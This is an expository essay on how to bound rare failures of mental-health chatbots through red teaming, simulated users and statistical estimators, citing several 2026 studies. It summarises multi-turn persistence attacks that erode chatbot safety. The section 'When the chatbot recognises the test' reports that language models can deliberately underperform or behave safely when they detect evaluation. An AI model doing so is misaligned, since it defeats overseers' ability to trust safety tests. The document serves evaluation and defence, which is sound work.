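Red teams often report the share of their attacks that succeeded. That share can change a great deal even when the chatbot stays the same. *TherapyProbe* (Chandra, Navneet and Zhang, 2026) used a language model to play patients talking to three open mental health chatbots. At each turn, the simulated patient used one of six strategies, such as expressing more distress or asking for validation. Choosing strategies at random uncovered 29 distinct paths to failure. With the same amount of computation, a search program that kept returning to promising conversations uncovered 67. Neither number estimates how often real patients would encounter a failure.

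Most of these failures weren't encouragement either. In the largest group, 19 of the 67, the chatbot kept affirming the user's hopelessness and never offered another view. That comes close to quiet agreement, and a test of single messages would probably miss it. All three chatbots had given crisis resources in 85% to 92% of replies to direct statements about suicide.

Some attacks consist of text that no ordinary user would type. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) therefore search for categories of realistic requests that lead a model to break its developer's rules. A company can check how often such a category occurs in its own traffic, which it can't usefully do for a string of odd characters.

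### What persistence does over a long conversation

A user can also put pressure on a chatbot by asking again. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested three open models with two opening requests, one for specialised medical advice and one for information about building weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and an automatic classifier, Llama Guard 4, marked every reply as safe or unsafe.

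In short conversations, both sides produced two versions of each message, so the conversation branched into a tree. Salmani and Lewis followed every branch to depth 11, which gave 2,048 paths per tree, and built ten trees for each model and request. Branching long conversations this way would have produced too many paths, so they ran 2,500 unbranched conversations per model and request to depth 101. Depth counts messages from both sides, so the chatbot replied 6 times in a short conversation and 51 times in a long one.

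| Model and request | Safe at first reply | Safe at depth 11 | Safe at depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The decline began around depth 3 or 4 and continued even when the classifier rated more of the simulated user's messages as safe. Salmani and Lewis suggest that the chatbot's earlier concessions, which stay in the conversation, make further ones more likely. They caution that a message can look harmless and still pursue the original request.

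The drop is large enough to be hard to dismiss, but it was measured on two requests, neither about self-harm, and repeating them thousands of times can't show how the chatbot would respond to others. The first column is also weak evidence, because each tree contains only two first replies. Ten trees give 20, and 20 safe replies are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. Salmani and Lewis didn't check the classifier against people, and a long hostile conversation may have affected its verdicts as well as the chatbot's replies.

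Even so, the result is evidence against judging a whole conversation safe from its first reply. If the invented company tested 30,000 opening messages and found no failures, it would still have no upper bound on the failure rate for the twentieth reply to someone who keeps asking after being refused.

### When a hard test can give a rate for ordinary users

Suppose 1% of at-risk conversations involve a user who keeps repeating a request after a refusal. To study these closely, the company draws 10,000 of them at random from real use, along with 10,000 of the other at-risk conversations. It finds 50 failures in the conversations with persistent users and none in the rest.

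| Group | Share of at-risk conversations | Share of test | Weight | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent users | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 50 |
| Other users | 99% | 50% | 1.98 | 0 |

The raw failure rate is 50 in 20,000, or 1 in 400. To recover the rate in use, the company weights each conversation by its group's share of real use divided by its share of the test:

(50 × 0.02 + 0 × 1.98)/20,000 = 1 in 20,000

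Importance sampling reweights a model's answers in the same way. Reweighting works here because the company knows how likely each conversation was to enter the test.

The estimate is half the claimed limit, but it doesn't yet support the claim. The test found no failures among 10,000 other users, but their failure rate could still be 3 in 10,000, which would put the overall rate at about 1 in 2,900. One failure among them would have added twice as much to the estimate as all 50 failures among persistent users. A test that concentrates on hard cases can therefore include too few ordinary ones to show that the overall rate is low.

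The tester may change the mix of tasks during the test, even in response to failures (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026, *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*). The tester must always know the ratio of each task's probability in deployment to its probability in the test, and that ratio must have an upper limit. Drawing a tenth of the tasks from the deployment distribution at every stage keeps the ratio at 10 or below for every task.

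A red team that improvises can't meet this condition. The weight depends on how likely the team was to write a particular message after forty failed attempts and how likely a person in crisis is to write the same one, and nobody can calculate either probability. Ecologists face a similar problem when they find a rare animal and then search the area around it. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) notes that they can correct for this with the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which divides each observation by its probability of selection. They can calculate that probability because their search, unlike the red team's, follows a written rule.

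*How catastrophic is your LLM?* describes a method that samples attacking conversations from a probability model and puts statistical bounds on the share that succeed. These bounds are more general than a list of successful attacks, but they apply only to the modelled conversations. To get a failure rate for users, the company would still need to know how often users have conversations like those.

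### What it means when a red team finds nothing

A company may also report that experts spent weeks attacking its chatbot without success. How much this should reassure anyone depends on how often the same experts would have succeeded against an unsafe chatbot and against an acceptable one. Kaur calls these probabilities *q*₁ and *q*₀. After *n* independent campaigns that find nothing, the likelihood ratio is

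[(1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀)]ⁿ

Kaur measures this evidence in bits, where each bit halves the odds that the chatbot is unsafe. The table uses Kaur's illustrative rates, which don't come from real red teams. It adds the probability that the chatbot is unsafe given the evidence, assuming even odds beforehand.

| Success against unsafe chatbot | Success against acceptable chatbot | Empty campaigns | Evidence of safety | Probability still unsafe |
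|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 3.17 bits | 10% |
| 90% | 85% | 1 | 0.58 bits | 40% |
| 90% | 85% | 5 | 2.92 bits | 12% |
| 90% | 90% | any number | 0 bits | 50% |

The attackers in every row succeed against 90% of unsafe chatbots, so that rate alone can't distinguish the rows. When a team that can break almost any chatbot fails to break one, this is little evidence that the chatbot is safe, because an unusual run of bad luck explains the failure about as well. The team's successes are also weak evidence, since if it breaks 90% of unsafe chatbots and 85% of safe ones, a success raises the odds that the chatbot is unsafe by only 6%.

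A discriminating campaign, by contrast, is very efficient. A tester using a fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to get 3.17 bits of evidence, if the unsafe rate is 1 in 1,000 and the acceptable rate is half that.

The invented company would struggle to design such a campaign for its own claim. A chatbot that meets the claim can still fail ten times a week, so a skilled team should be able to make it fail, and *q*₀ will be high. Limiting the team to a few realistic messages would lower *q*₀ but probably also *q*₁. Red teaming can more easily show whether a chatbot yields to mild pressure than whether its failure rate is 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 20,000.

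In Kaur's formula, a whole campaign counts as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred messages and chooses each in light of the last reply. Treating the messages as a hundred independent trials at 90% and 10% would turn 3.17 bits into 317, which is more certainty than the campaign could justify. A second trial has to start from scratch, with another operator or random seed and without the first team's notes.

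The company also has to measure *q*₁. To do so, it must run the same kind of campaign against a positive control, a reference model that it knows to be unsafe. Kaur writes that AI laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their red teams succeed against them. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether a campaign that finds no failures reflects a safe chatbot or a weak red team.

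Measuring the two rates takes many campaigns. Suppose the team succeeds in 9 of 10 campaigns against the unsafe reference and in 1 of 10 against an acceptable one. At 95% confidence for each, *q*₁ could be as low as 61% and *q*₀ as high as 39%. A campaign that finds no failures would then provide only about 0.6 bits of evidence instead of 3.17. The acceptable reference is also harder to find, because the company would already have to know that the model is acceptable.

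The unsafe reference model must also fail in the way the team is trying to detect. A model trained to endorse suicide openly may be easy to expose, and a team that exposes it every time could still miss a chatbot that gradually comes to agree with a suicidal user over 30 friendly replies. An older model with documented failures in real conversations would be a better control.

### Kinds of failure that nobody has found yet

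A red team's list of failures also gives some indication of whether the team has missed other kinds. If most kinds of failure on the list have turned up only once, there are probably many more to find, but if most have turned up many times, the team has probably found the common ones.

The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, makes this precise. The probability that the next observation belongs to a kind not yet seen is approximately

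number of kinds seen exactly once/number of observations

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this estimate to fuzzing, in which a program tests other software by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs. In one example, a fuzzer called AFL tested a program that reads image files, and Böhme counted the different paths that inputs took through the code. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the next input had about a 7 in a million chance of taking a new path. After a day, the chance had fallen to about 8 in 10 million. The fuzzer never found a crash, but any input that causes an undiscovered crash must take a new path, so the chance of a new path is also an estimated upper limit on the chance of such a crash.

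Suppose the invented company examines 250,000 at-risk conversations from real use and finds 25 failures. Reviewers sort them into nine kinds. Five kinds occurred once, two occurred twice, and two account for the other 16 failures. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that an at-risk conversation produces a new kind of failure is 5/250,000, or 1 in 50,000. With 100,000 at-risk conversations a week, the company should expect about two such failures next week.

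A related formula, Chao1, estimates how many kinds exist in total. It adds *f*₁²/(2*f*₂) to the number already found, where *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the numbers of kinds seen once and twice. Here it adds 25/4, for a total of about 15. *Knowing when to stop* (2025), a study of catalogues of liturgical chant, notes that the formula gives a lower bound on average, so the true total may be higher. Individual estimates can be too high or too low. For the image program, Chao1 gave about 6,400 paths after 12 hours but 5,408 after a week.

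Both estimates depend on what counts as one kind of failure. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) grouped pieces of language-model output by how many words they shared. With a strict rule, almost every piece was its own kind, and the supply of new kinds looked endless. With a looser rule, the same data gave totals of about 191 kinds for one task and 550 for another. The company would face the same choice in deciding, for example, whether a farewell note to a parent and one to a friend are the same kind of failure.

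One bad conversation may also contain several new kinds of failure at once, such as approval of suicide followed by help with a note. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) describes an imaginary program in which a single run reaches 23 new pieces of code. The usual estimate then gives a probability of 23, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one piece seen only once. On real programs, this reduced the typical error to a fifth. The company should likewise count conversations rather than the faults within them.

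For rare failures, the guaranteed accuracy of the Good-Turing estimate is poor. By a general result that *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reproduces, an estimate from *N* independent observations is, with 95% confidence, within

1/*N* + 2.42 × √(ln 80/*N*)

of the truth. For 250,000 conversations, that is about one percentage point, or 500 times the company's estimate. Guaranteeing an error below 1 in 10,000 in this way would take about 2.6 billion conversations.

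Li and colleagues get much tighter bounds by treating the test as a series of bets. The tester starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below some limit *u*. Each conversation without a new kind multiplies the money by 1 + λ*u*, and each one with a new kind multiplies it by 1 − λ(1 − *u*), where λ is the size of the bet. If the true chance is at least *u*, the tester makes no profit on average, and the probability that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. If the money does reach 20 units, the tester can stop and report that the chance is below *u*. The tester can check the total after every conversation without raising the 5% limit.

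With the largest bet and a limit of 1 in 10,000, the money reaches 20 units after about 30,000 conversations without a new kind of failure, the same number the rule of three requires. The full method needs more conversations because it spreads the money over many bet sizes and starting points. Li and colleagues tried it on about 5,000 real sessions with AI coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds. It took 3,045 sessions on average to get the bound below 10%, which is a thousand times higher than the company's limit.

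All these formulas assume that the observations come from a fixed source, but a red team is not a fixed source. When a fuzzer such as AFL finds an input that reaches new code, it builds further inputs from that one, so its chance of finding a particular error rises during the search. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the standard estimates systematically and substantially understate the remaining risk, although Böhme's early experiments had suggested that they worked reasonably well. An engineer who relied on them might stop the search when it needed to run orders of magnitude longer.

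People also learn during a search. A red team may spend a week on variations of one idea until it finds nothing new and the Good-Turing estimate approaches zero. New kinds of failure may then turn up every hour once someone thinks of another approach.

Two independent teams can partly check how many kinds of failure they have missed by using capture-recapture, a method for counting animals. Ecologists mark the animals they catch, release them and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Suppose team A finds 20 kinds of failure and team B finds 15, with 6 on both lists. Team B has found 30% of A's kinds. If it has also found 30% of all kinds, there are 15/0.3 = 50, of which the two teams have found 29.

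If the teams had read the same papers and tried the same attacks, they might have had 12 kinds in common. The estimate would then be 25 kinds, with only two left to find, but the extra overlap would come only from their shared habits. Failures that are easy for everyone to find also make the estimate too low. Teams that divide the work will overlap too little, which makes the estimate too high. Even a correct total wouldn't measure how often users encounter the missing kinds.

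### When the chatbot recognises the test

Every method so far relies on the chatbot behaving the same way in tests as in use. Kaur cites research showing that language models can deliberately underperform when they detect a test. A model that can hide an ability this way might also hide a tendency to encourage self-harm. Red-team conversations may be especially easy to recognise, because few real users try six approaches in ten minutes.

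If the invented chatbot recognises 80% of test conversations and never fails in those, only 6,000 of 30,000 clean conversations carry information about its usual behaviour, and the bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000. If it recognises all of them, the test gives no bound. Adding other tests may not help. Kaur argues that if a model adopts one cautious policy whenever it detects a test, the combined evidence from all the tests it detects can't exceed what that single policy reveals.

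Recognition also weakens the positive control. Suppose the red team succeeds in 90% of campaigns against the unsafe reference model, but an equally unsafe target would detect half of the campaigns and behave well throughout them. The team would then succeed in only 45% of campaigns against that target. With *q*₀ still at 10%, a campaign that finds no failure provides 0.7 bits of evidence, but a company relying on its reference model would report 3.17 bits.

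## Does a result hold for users more vulnerable than those in the test?

A chatbot may fail more often with some users than with others, even if it behaves the same way in tests as in use. The overall failure rate is an average of each group's rate, weighted by the group's share of at-risk conversations, so a small group adds little to it even when its own rate is high. For example, users who have already planned a suicide attempt might account for only 1% of at-risk conversations on the invented service.

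| Group | Conversations per week | Failure rate | Failures per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with a plan | 1,000 | 1 in 200 | 5 |
| Other at-risk users | 99,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 4.95 |
| All at-risk users | 100,000 | 1 in 10,050 | 9.95 |

The company's claim is true here, but the failure rate for users with a plan to harm themselves is 50 times the claimed limit. These users account for 1% of the at-risk conversations and half of the failures.

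A random sample of 30,000 at-risk conversations contains only about 300 with users who have a plan. The chatbot would get through all 300 without a failure 22% of the time, and by the rule of three, that result would only support an upper limit of 1 in 100 on the group's failure rate. To support a limit of 1 in 10,000, the company needs 30,000 conversations with these users without a failure, which is about 30 weeks of traffic.

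Every other group needs its own zero-failure bound. If the company tests ten groups and wants 95% confidence that all ten bounds hold, it can allow only a 0.5% chance of error for each, so each group needs about 53,000 clean conversations. Groups also overlap, since one user may be a teenager, have psychosis and write in Chinese. Five age bands, six conditions and four languages make 120 combinations, which would require 3.6 million clean conversations even at 30,000 each. Companies are unlikely to test them all, so they will have to apply results from some users to others.

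### When the test and real use have different mixes

Suppose a mental health charity wants to offer the chatbot to its clients. Among the charity's at-risk conversations, 20% involve a user with a plan, compared with 1% in the company's test. Let *t*(*c*) be the share of the test that consists of conversations of kind *c*, *d*(*c*) the share in deployment (which reliability engineers would take from an operational profile) and *f*(*c*) the failure rate for that kind. Multiplying and dividing each term by *t*(*c*) gives

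deployment rate = Σ *d*(*c*) *f*(*c*) = Σ *t*(*c*) × [*d*(*c*)/*t*(*c*)] × *f*(*c*)

If no kind of conversation is more than *M* times as common in deployment as in the test, the ratio in brackets never exceeds *M*, so

deployment rate ≤ *M* × test rate

If a test of *n* conversations finds no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n* in the test and about 3*M*/*n* in deployment. *M* is 20 for the charity, so the company needs 600,000 conversations without a failure instead of 30,000.

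The factor of 20 covers the worst case, in which the chatbot fails only with users who have a plan. About 6,000 of the 600,000 conversations involve such users, enough to limit the chatbot's failure rate with them to 1 in 2,000. Such users account for a fifth of the charity's conversations, so the overall limit there is 1 in 10,000. The company could reach the same limit by sampling 30,000 conversations with the charity's own clients and finding no failures.

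The bound assumes that, for each kind of conversation, the chatbot fails equally often in both places. This may not hold for a kind as broad as "users with a plan", because the charity's clients with a plan may be more isolated, or write less openly, than the company's. Using narrower kinds makes the assumption safer, but *M* then tends to be larger and harder to estimate. If a kind of conversation occurs in real use but not in the test, *M* is infinite and there is no bound.

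Sometimes the company knows only how far apart the two mixes are overall. The usual measure is the total variation distance:

δ = ½ Σ |*d*(*c*) − *t*(*c*)|

This is also the largest possible difference between any set of conversations' share of deployment and its share of the test. The share of failing conversations can therefore be at most δ higher in deployment. If δ is 0.01, even a billion clean test conversations couldn't rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100, because the 1% of real use that the test missed could consist entirely of failures. More testing can't lower the upper limit on the failure rate below δ, so a claim of 1 in 10,000 needs a δ smaller than 0.0001.

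For the charity, δ is 0.19, so if the company knew only δ, it couldn't rule out failures in 19% of conversations. If it knew that *M* was 20, 30,000 clean conversations would rule out any failure rate above 1 in 500. Knowing which kinds of conversation the test underrepresents, and by how much, helps far more than knowing the overall distance.

If the company knows neither number and makes no other assumption linking the test to real use, a chatbot could pass any number of test conversations with English-speaking adults and still fail in every conversation with Chinese-speaking teenagers. The company may have good reasons to think this unlikely, such as having trained the model on both languages, but it would need evidence from outside the test to support them.

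### Reweighting a test to fit a more vulnerable population

Instead of running a new test, the company could reweight its old one to match the charity's clients, giving each conversation the weight *w* = *d*(*c*)/*t*(*c*). The 300 conversations with users who have a plan get a weight of 20 each, and the other 29,700 get about 0.81. The effective sample size is

(Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*² = 30,000²/139,394 ≈ 6,500

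This formula describes how much unequal weights increase the variance of an average when the outcome is unrelated to the weights. Putting 6,500 into the rule of three would give the company a bound of about 1 in 2,150, which is too optimistic because failures may be concentrated among the users with the largest weights. The 300 clean conversations with users who have a plan are still consistent with a failure rate of 1 in 100 for those users. A fifth of that is 1 in 500, the same limit that *M* gives.

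The standard error doesn't warn of this problem. Like the bootstrap's estimate of uncertainty, it is zero whenever nothing failed, whatever the weights.

Reweighting also works only for traits that the tester has recorded. Suppose the company knows its test users' ages and languages but not whether they have a plan. If the charity's clients have the same mix of ages and languages, every weight is 1 and the estimate stays at 1 in 10,050, but with the failure rates in the table above, the true rate for these clients would be about 1 in 960.

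A chatbot can't directly observe a user's intent or isolation. It responds only to text and whatever else the service supplies, so weighting by the full text of each conversation would, in principle, capture any effect these traits have on its replies. But nobody can calculate how often each possible conversation occurs in each population. A user who is hiding a plan and one who has none may send the same first message and differ only later, depending on what the chatbot asks.

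### Each reply changes what the user writes next

A tester can collect opening messages and send them to a new chatbot, but can't reuse the rest of a conversation in the same way. The probability of a conversation is a product over its turns:

Π (probability of the user's message given everything so far) × (probability of the chatbot's reply given everything so far)

Updating the chatbot changes its replies, which changes what users write next. If a test reuses user messages from conversations with an older version, the user might refuse a suggestion that the new version never made. The mismatch grows with each turn, so fixed prompts can't represent a long exchange.

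Simulated users, which Transluce also relied on, can respond to whatever the chatbot writes, but small differences between them and real users can multiply over a conversation. If a real user were up to 1.2 times as likely as the simulated one to send each message, *M* for a conversation with 20 user messages could be as high as 1.2²⁰, or about 38. The company would then need about 1.15 million clean conversations.

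*Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used simulated users to study how risk develops over a conversation. Its framework, SIM-VAIL, pairs each of five psychological vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with each of six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed or getting permission to do something risky. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each of the 30 resulting profiles in three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten turns.

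In SIM-VAIL, a judge model scored every turn from 1 to 10 on 13 dimensions, including overall concerning behaviour, with no single threshold for passing. According to the scoring guide in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), the *Nature Medicine* version of the study, a 10 for self-harm can mean that the chatbot endorsed self-harm or that it repeatedly failed to respond to signs of danger. The score therefore combines encouragement with failure to respond, which needs to be counted separately.

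Concerning behaviour generally increased as conversations went on, most steeply for simulated users with mania or psychosis. The conversations fell into four groups: some stayed at low risk, some worsened gradually, some worsened soon after the first turn, and some worsened and then recovered. A conversation could end early if the simulated user had achieved its aim, so the later turns may include fewer of the worst conversations, and the true increase may be larger.

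The researchers tested whether one message affects what follows by having a model rewrite a user's message or a chatbot's reply to calm the situation. The University of Oxford reported that replacing a single concerning reply early in a conversation made later exchanges safer. This is more direct evidence than the rising scores, which could also come from simulated users who pushed harder over time.

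The way users apply pressure can change when a chatbot fails without changing whether it fails. In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 play 50 invented patients in conversations of up to 20 turns with DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3. In one condition, the patient followed a planned escalation whatever the chatbot replied. In the other, the patient looked in each reply for signs that the chatbot was giving way and pressed harder there.

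In *Large Language Models in Multi-Turn Mental Health Dialogues* (2026), a conversation failed when the chatbot first breached any of six boundaries. Breaches included approving of or encouraging self-harm, but also promising that everything would be fine, acting as a doctor and giving direct medical advice. The accepted version reports breaches in 131 of 150 conversations with planned pressure and 132 of 150 with adaptive pressure. The first breach came after an average of 8.21 turns with planned pressure and 4.64 with adaptive pressure. If the test had stopped after five turns, the results for the two conditions would probably have looked very different.

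Most of those breaches were false reassurance or similar faults, and approval of self-harm was among the rarer kinds. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* notes that talk of a relationship between user and chatbot usually first appears after the second turn and then increases. It argues that grading only the final reply will miss where pressure accumulates in the conversation.

### How closely simulated users resemble people

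The best direct comparison of simulated and real users comes from customer service. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, asked 451 people to play customers in 165 tasks, such as changing a flight, with an automated agent. They gave 31 language models the same roles and compared the results on an index from 0 to 100. The index is the average of six scores:

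- four for behaviour, covering the user's style, how they give information, how they ask for clarification and how they react to errors
- one for how closely the agent's success rate matches its success rate with people
- one for how closely ratings of the service match people's ratings

Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when the researchers compared them with one another, while the best simulator scored 76.0. The simulated customers were too cooperative, gave too much information at the start and seldom objected when the agent made a mistake. As a result, the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. More capable models were not reliably better simulators.

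In the study's main comparison, the agent's success rate with simulators differed from its rate with people by 10 to 22 percentage points on average, after grouping tasks by difficulty. Its rate differed by about 8 points even between separate groups of people. The company's claim concerns a hundredth of a percentage point, so a simulator could resemble people very well by these standards and still lead to the wrong conclusion about the claim.

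*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) likewise describes ordinary language models playing users as predictable, cooperative and well structured. In a conversation about suicide, such a simulated user might describe their feelings clearly and accept the first offer of help, which would make the test too easy. Testers often instruct simulated users to hide information or keep pushing, but this can make the test too hard. SIM-VAIL deliberately pressures chatbots, and the University of Oxford warns against reading its results as estimates of how often concerning exchanges occur in ordinary use.

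Testers of mental health chatbots usually ask clinicians whether the simulated users are realistic. Before running SAFE-Teen, Mock and colleagues had four clinicians assess ten conversations without telling them which of two models had played the teenager. The chosen model, GPT-5.6 Terra, got seven ratings of "very realistic" and five of "mostly realistic", but no teenagers reviewed its messages.

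The clinical check of SIM-VAIL was larger, with 27 clinicians rating 488 exchanges, each made up of one message and one reply. They rated whether a real person might write the message and, separately, how safe the reply was. This can expose messages that sound artificial, but not a user who behaves implausibly over a whole conversation.

Neither method tests whether the mix of simulated users matches the mix of real ones. A simulator's messages could all sound genuine even if it never produced a user who types three words and leaves. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) addresses this by grouping real and simulated users by behaviour and comparing how common each group is. It also cites earlier findings that tests with simulated users can obscure differences between demographic groups, which a tester would need to find here.

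A guessing test shows how demanding the requirement is. Give a reader an equal mix of real and simulated conversations and ask which are which. The best possible reader would be right with probability

(1 + δ)/2

where δ is the total variation distance between the two kinds. If clinicians guess correctly 60% of the time, δ is at least 0.2. To support a claim of 1 in 10,000 from δ alone, even the best possible reader could be right no more than 50.005% of the time. Confirming that would take hundreds of millions of guesses, and a poor score might only mean that these particular readers had missed the differences.

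### Which users get worse replies

Simulated users are more useful for finding differences between groups than for estimating the failure rate in real use, because a tester can keep the chatbot the same and change one thing about the user. In SIM-VAIL, concerning behaviour was highest for simulated users with psychosis or mania and lowest for those with obsessive-compulsive disorder. The user's aim also affected the results. Scores for obsessive-compulsive disorder were generally low, except when the user sought dependence on the chatbot or help with risky actions. For users with depression, the chatbots enabled self-harm more strongly when the user romanticised their suffering.

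A test of depressed users who only want reassurance could therefore miss the worst failures with depressed users. SIM-VAIL ran only three conversations for each combination of profile and chatbot, too few to show that the failure rate for any one combination is low. Even if all three had no failures, the rate could still be as high as 63%. The study compares average scores across many conversations, which takes far less data than showing that a failure is rare.

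A user's needs also change as a crisis develops. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users who have suicidal thoughts with simulated users who are planning an attempt. A language model played six users, from teenagers to an elderly widow, at both stages. It held 960 conversations of 20 turns each through the public interfaces of four general chatbots and two companion apps, which offer an artificial friend or partner. The study tested three characters on one of the apps, Character.AI.

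A judge model flagged nine kinds of harmful behaviour. Some count as encouragement, such as giving methods or moving the user closer to an attempt, but others do not, such as playing down a user's distress or taking the place of professional care. A conversation failed if it had at least one flag, and Liao and colleagues also counted conversations with five or more flags. The table gives the average number of flags per conversation for the chatbots whose results they report at both stages.

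| Chatbot | User with suicidal thoughts | User planning an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 10.6 | 21.2 |
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 12.2 | 17.9 |
| Replika | 6.0 | 18.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 8.9 | 15.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.0 | 1.3 |

A test with only the first group would make Replika look safer than Grok 4.3, while a test with only the second would reverse the order. GPT-5.5 did better with users who had a plan, perhaps because they expressed the danger more openly. Because the group that fares worst depends on the chatbot, a company can't test only the group that seems most vulnerable and treat the result as an upper limit for everyone else.

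Even the safest chatbots in the study often failed under the one-flag rule. Claude Sonnet 5 had at least one flag in 46.7% of conversations and GPT-5.5 in 48.3%, but they had five or more flags in only 10.0% and 16.7% of conversations, respectively. For the companion apps, the share of conversations with five or more flags ranged from 76.7% to 92.5% across apps and characters. In 170 of the companion apps' 240 conversations with users planning an attempt, the judge found at least one of the three most direct harms: giving methods, moving the user towards an attempt, or glorifying or normalising suicide.

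Six experts reviewed the definitions of these behaviours, but their review doesn't measure how accurately the judge applied them. Liao and colleagues caution that the judge may also respond more strongly to explicit talk of a plan. That could explain part of the increase for the companion apps and Grok, though not the decrease for GPT-5.5.

How a user responds to the chatbot can matter as much as their condition. Mock and colleagues had clinicians write 106 scenarios about teenagers aged 13 to 17 and developed these into 983 versions. When a chatbot offered help, refused a request or asked about something the simulated teenager had not mentioned, the software copied the conversation and gave the teenager a different response in each copy, such as accepting help in one and declining it in another. Because the copies were identical up to that point, consistent differences afterwards must come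 from the teenager's response.

A judge rated 32,555 conversations on whichever of 22 criteria applied, marking each as a pass, a partial pass or a fail. One criterion prohibits encouraging self-harm or helping a teenager to do it or hide it. Most of the others cover different problems, such as missing signs of suicide risk, diagnosing an illness or fostering dependence on the chatbot. The overall failure rate was 43.3% of criteria without the teen-aware system prompt and 24.9% with it. Because these rates combine different criteria, they don't measure how many conversations encouraged self-harm.

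Counted separately for each of the teenager's responses, the rates were lower. Without the prompt, chatbots failed 19.9% of applicable criteria when the teenager accepted help and 23.7% when the teenager declined it. The difference was larger for particular faults:

| Fault and teenager's response | Increase in failures without the prompt | Increase with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Fostering emotional dependence, after the teenager declined help | 17.6 points | 1.6 points |
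| Diagnosing a mental health condition, after the teenager pushed back on a limit | 11.8 points | 9.9 points |

The prompt almost removed the effect of declining help on emotional dependence but left most of the effect of pushback on diagnosis, so a developer can't assume that a safeguard that protects one kind of user will protect another. The pushback comparison also leaves out the chatbots' worst performances. It includes only conversations where the chatbot set a limit, because the teenager had nothing to push back against when the chatbot complied at once.

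SAFE-Teen simulated only teenage users, so it can't show whether chatbots treat teenagers worse than adults. Its prompt combined the user's age with several safety instructions, and the study doesn't separate their effects. The study also has too few conversations to show that the failure rate for teenagers is very low. Each chatbot had about 900 conversations with the prompt and 900 without it. Even if none of the 900 in one condition had encouraged self-harm, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1 in 300 assuming the conversations were independent, or about 1 in 35 if all versions of a scenario had the same outcome.

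Users also differ by language, and testers often check only one. Cheng and colleagues ran their invented patients in English and Chinese and found that breaches were significantly more common in Chinese. They suggest that Chinese speakers may express distress less directly, and that chatbots may respond to these subtler signs with misplaced reassurance. But they don't give a breach rate for each language, and comparing breaches of every kind together can't show whether encouragement of self-harm differed.

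GPT-5.2 both played the patients and judged the replies, so it may have applied more pressure or judged more strictly in Chinese. In a blinded check of 231 turns, a model from another family and the researchers confirmed 98.2% of the breaches GPT-5.2 had flagged. Overall, most of the flagged breaches were therefore probably real, but the check doesn't show that GPT-5.2 detected breaches equally well in both languages.

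Unequal sensitivity would also matter in a test that found no failures. If the invented company's judge caught 80% of failures in English but only 40% in Chinese, the company would need 37,500 at-risk conversations with no detected failures in English and 75,000 in Chinese to support the same limit for both groups.

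## How do reliability engineers support claims of very rare failure?

Engineers met this problem when computers began to control aircraft. The best-known target for critical aircraft systems is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that this target isn't extravagant. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 1 in 10 chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

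No one can confirm the target by testing. In the same year, Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long a tester would have to wait to see one failure in a system that fails on one in a billion ten-hour flights.

| Copies running at once | Expected wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
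| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Aircraft computers are expensive, so testers could rarely run more than ten at once. Butler and Finelli also considered a system that receives only one input a month in use. If each test took a tenth of a second, the testing time would drop to 16 days. A chatbot is closer to that case, because a developer can run thousands of test conversations at once. The company behind the invented service also needs only 30,000 conversations without a failure.

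That number is small partly because the claim allows about 520 failures a year. Suppose the company reasoned as aircraft engineers do and wanted at most a 10% chance of any failure in a year. It would need a failure rate of about 1 in 49 million at-risk conversations. Testing to support that rate would take 148 million at-risk conversations without a failure, which is more than 28 years of the service's at-risk traffic.

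### What a clean record predicts

Passengers and users care less about a bound on the failure rate than about what will happen next, so Littlewood and Strigini asked how long a system that has never failed in testing is likely to keep working.

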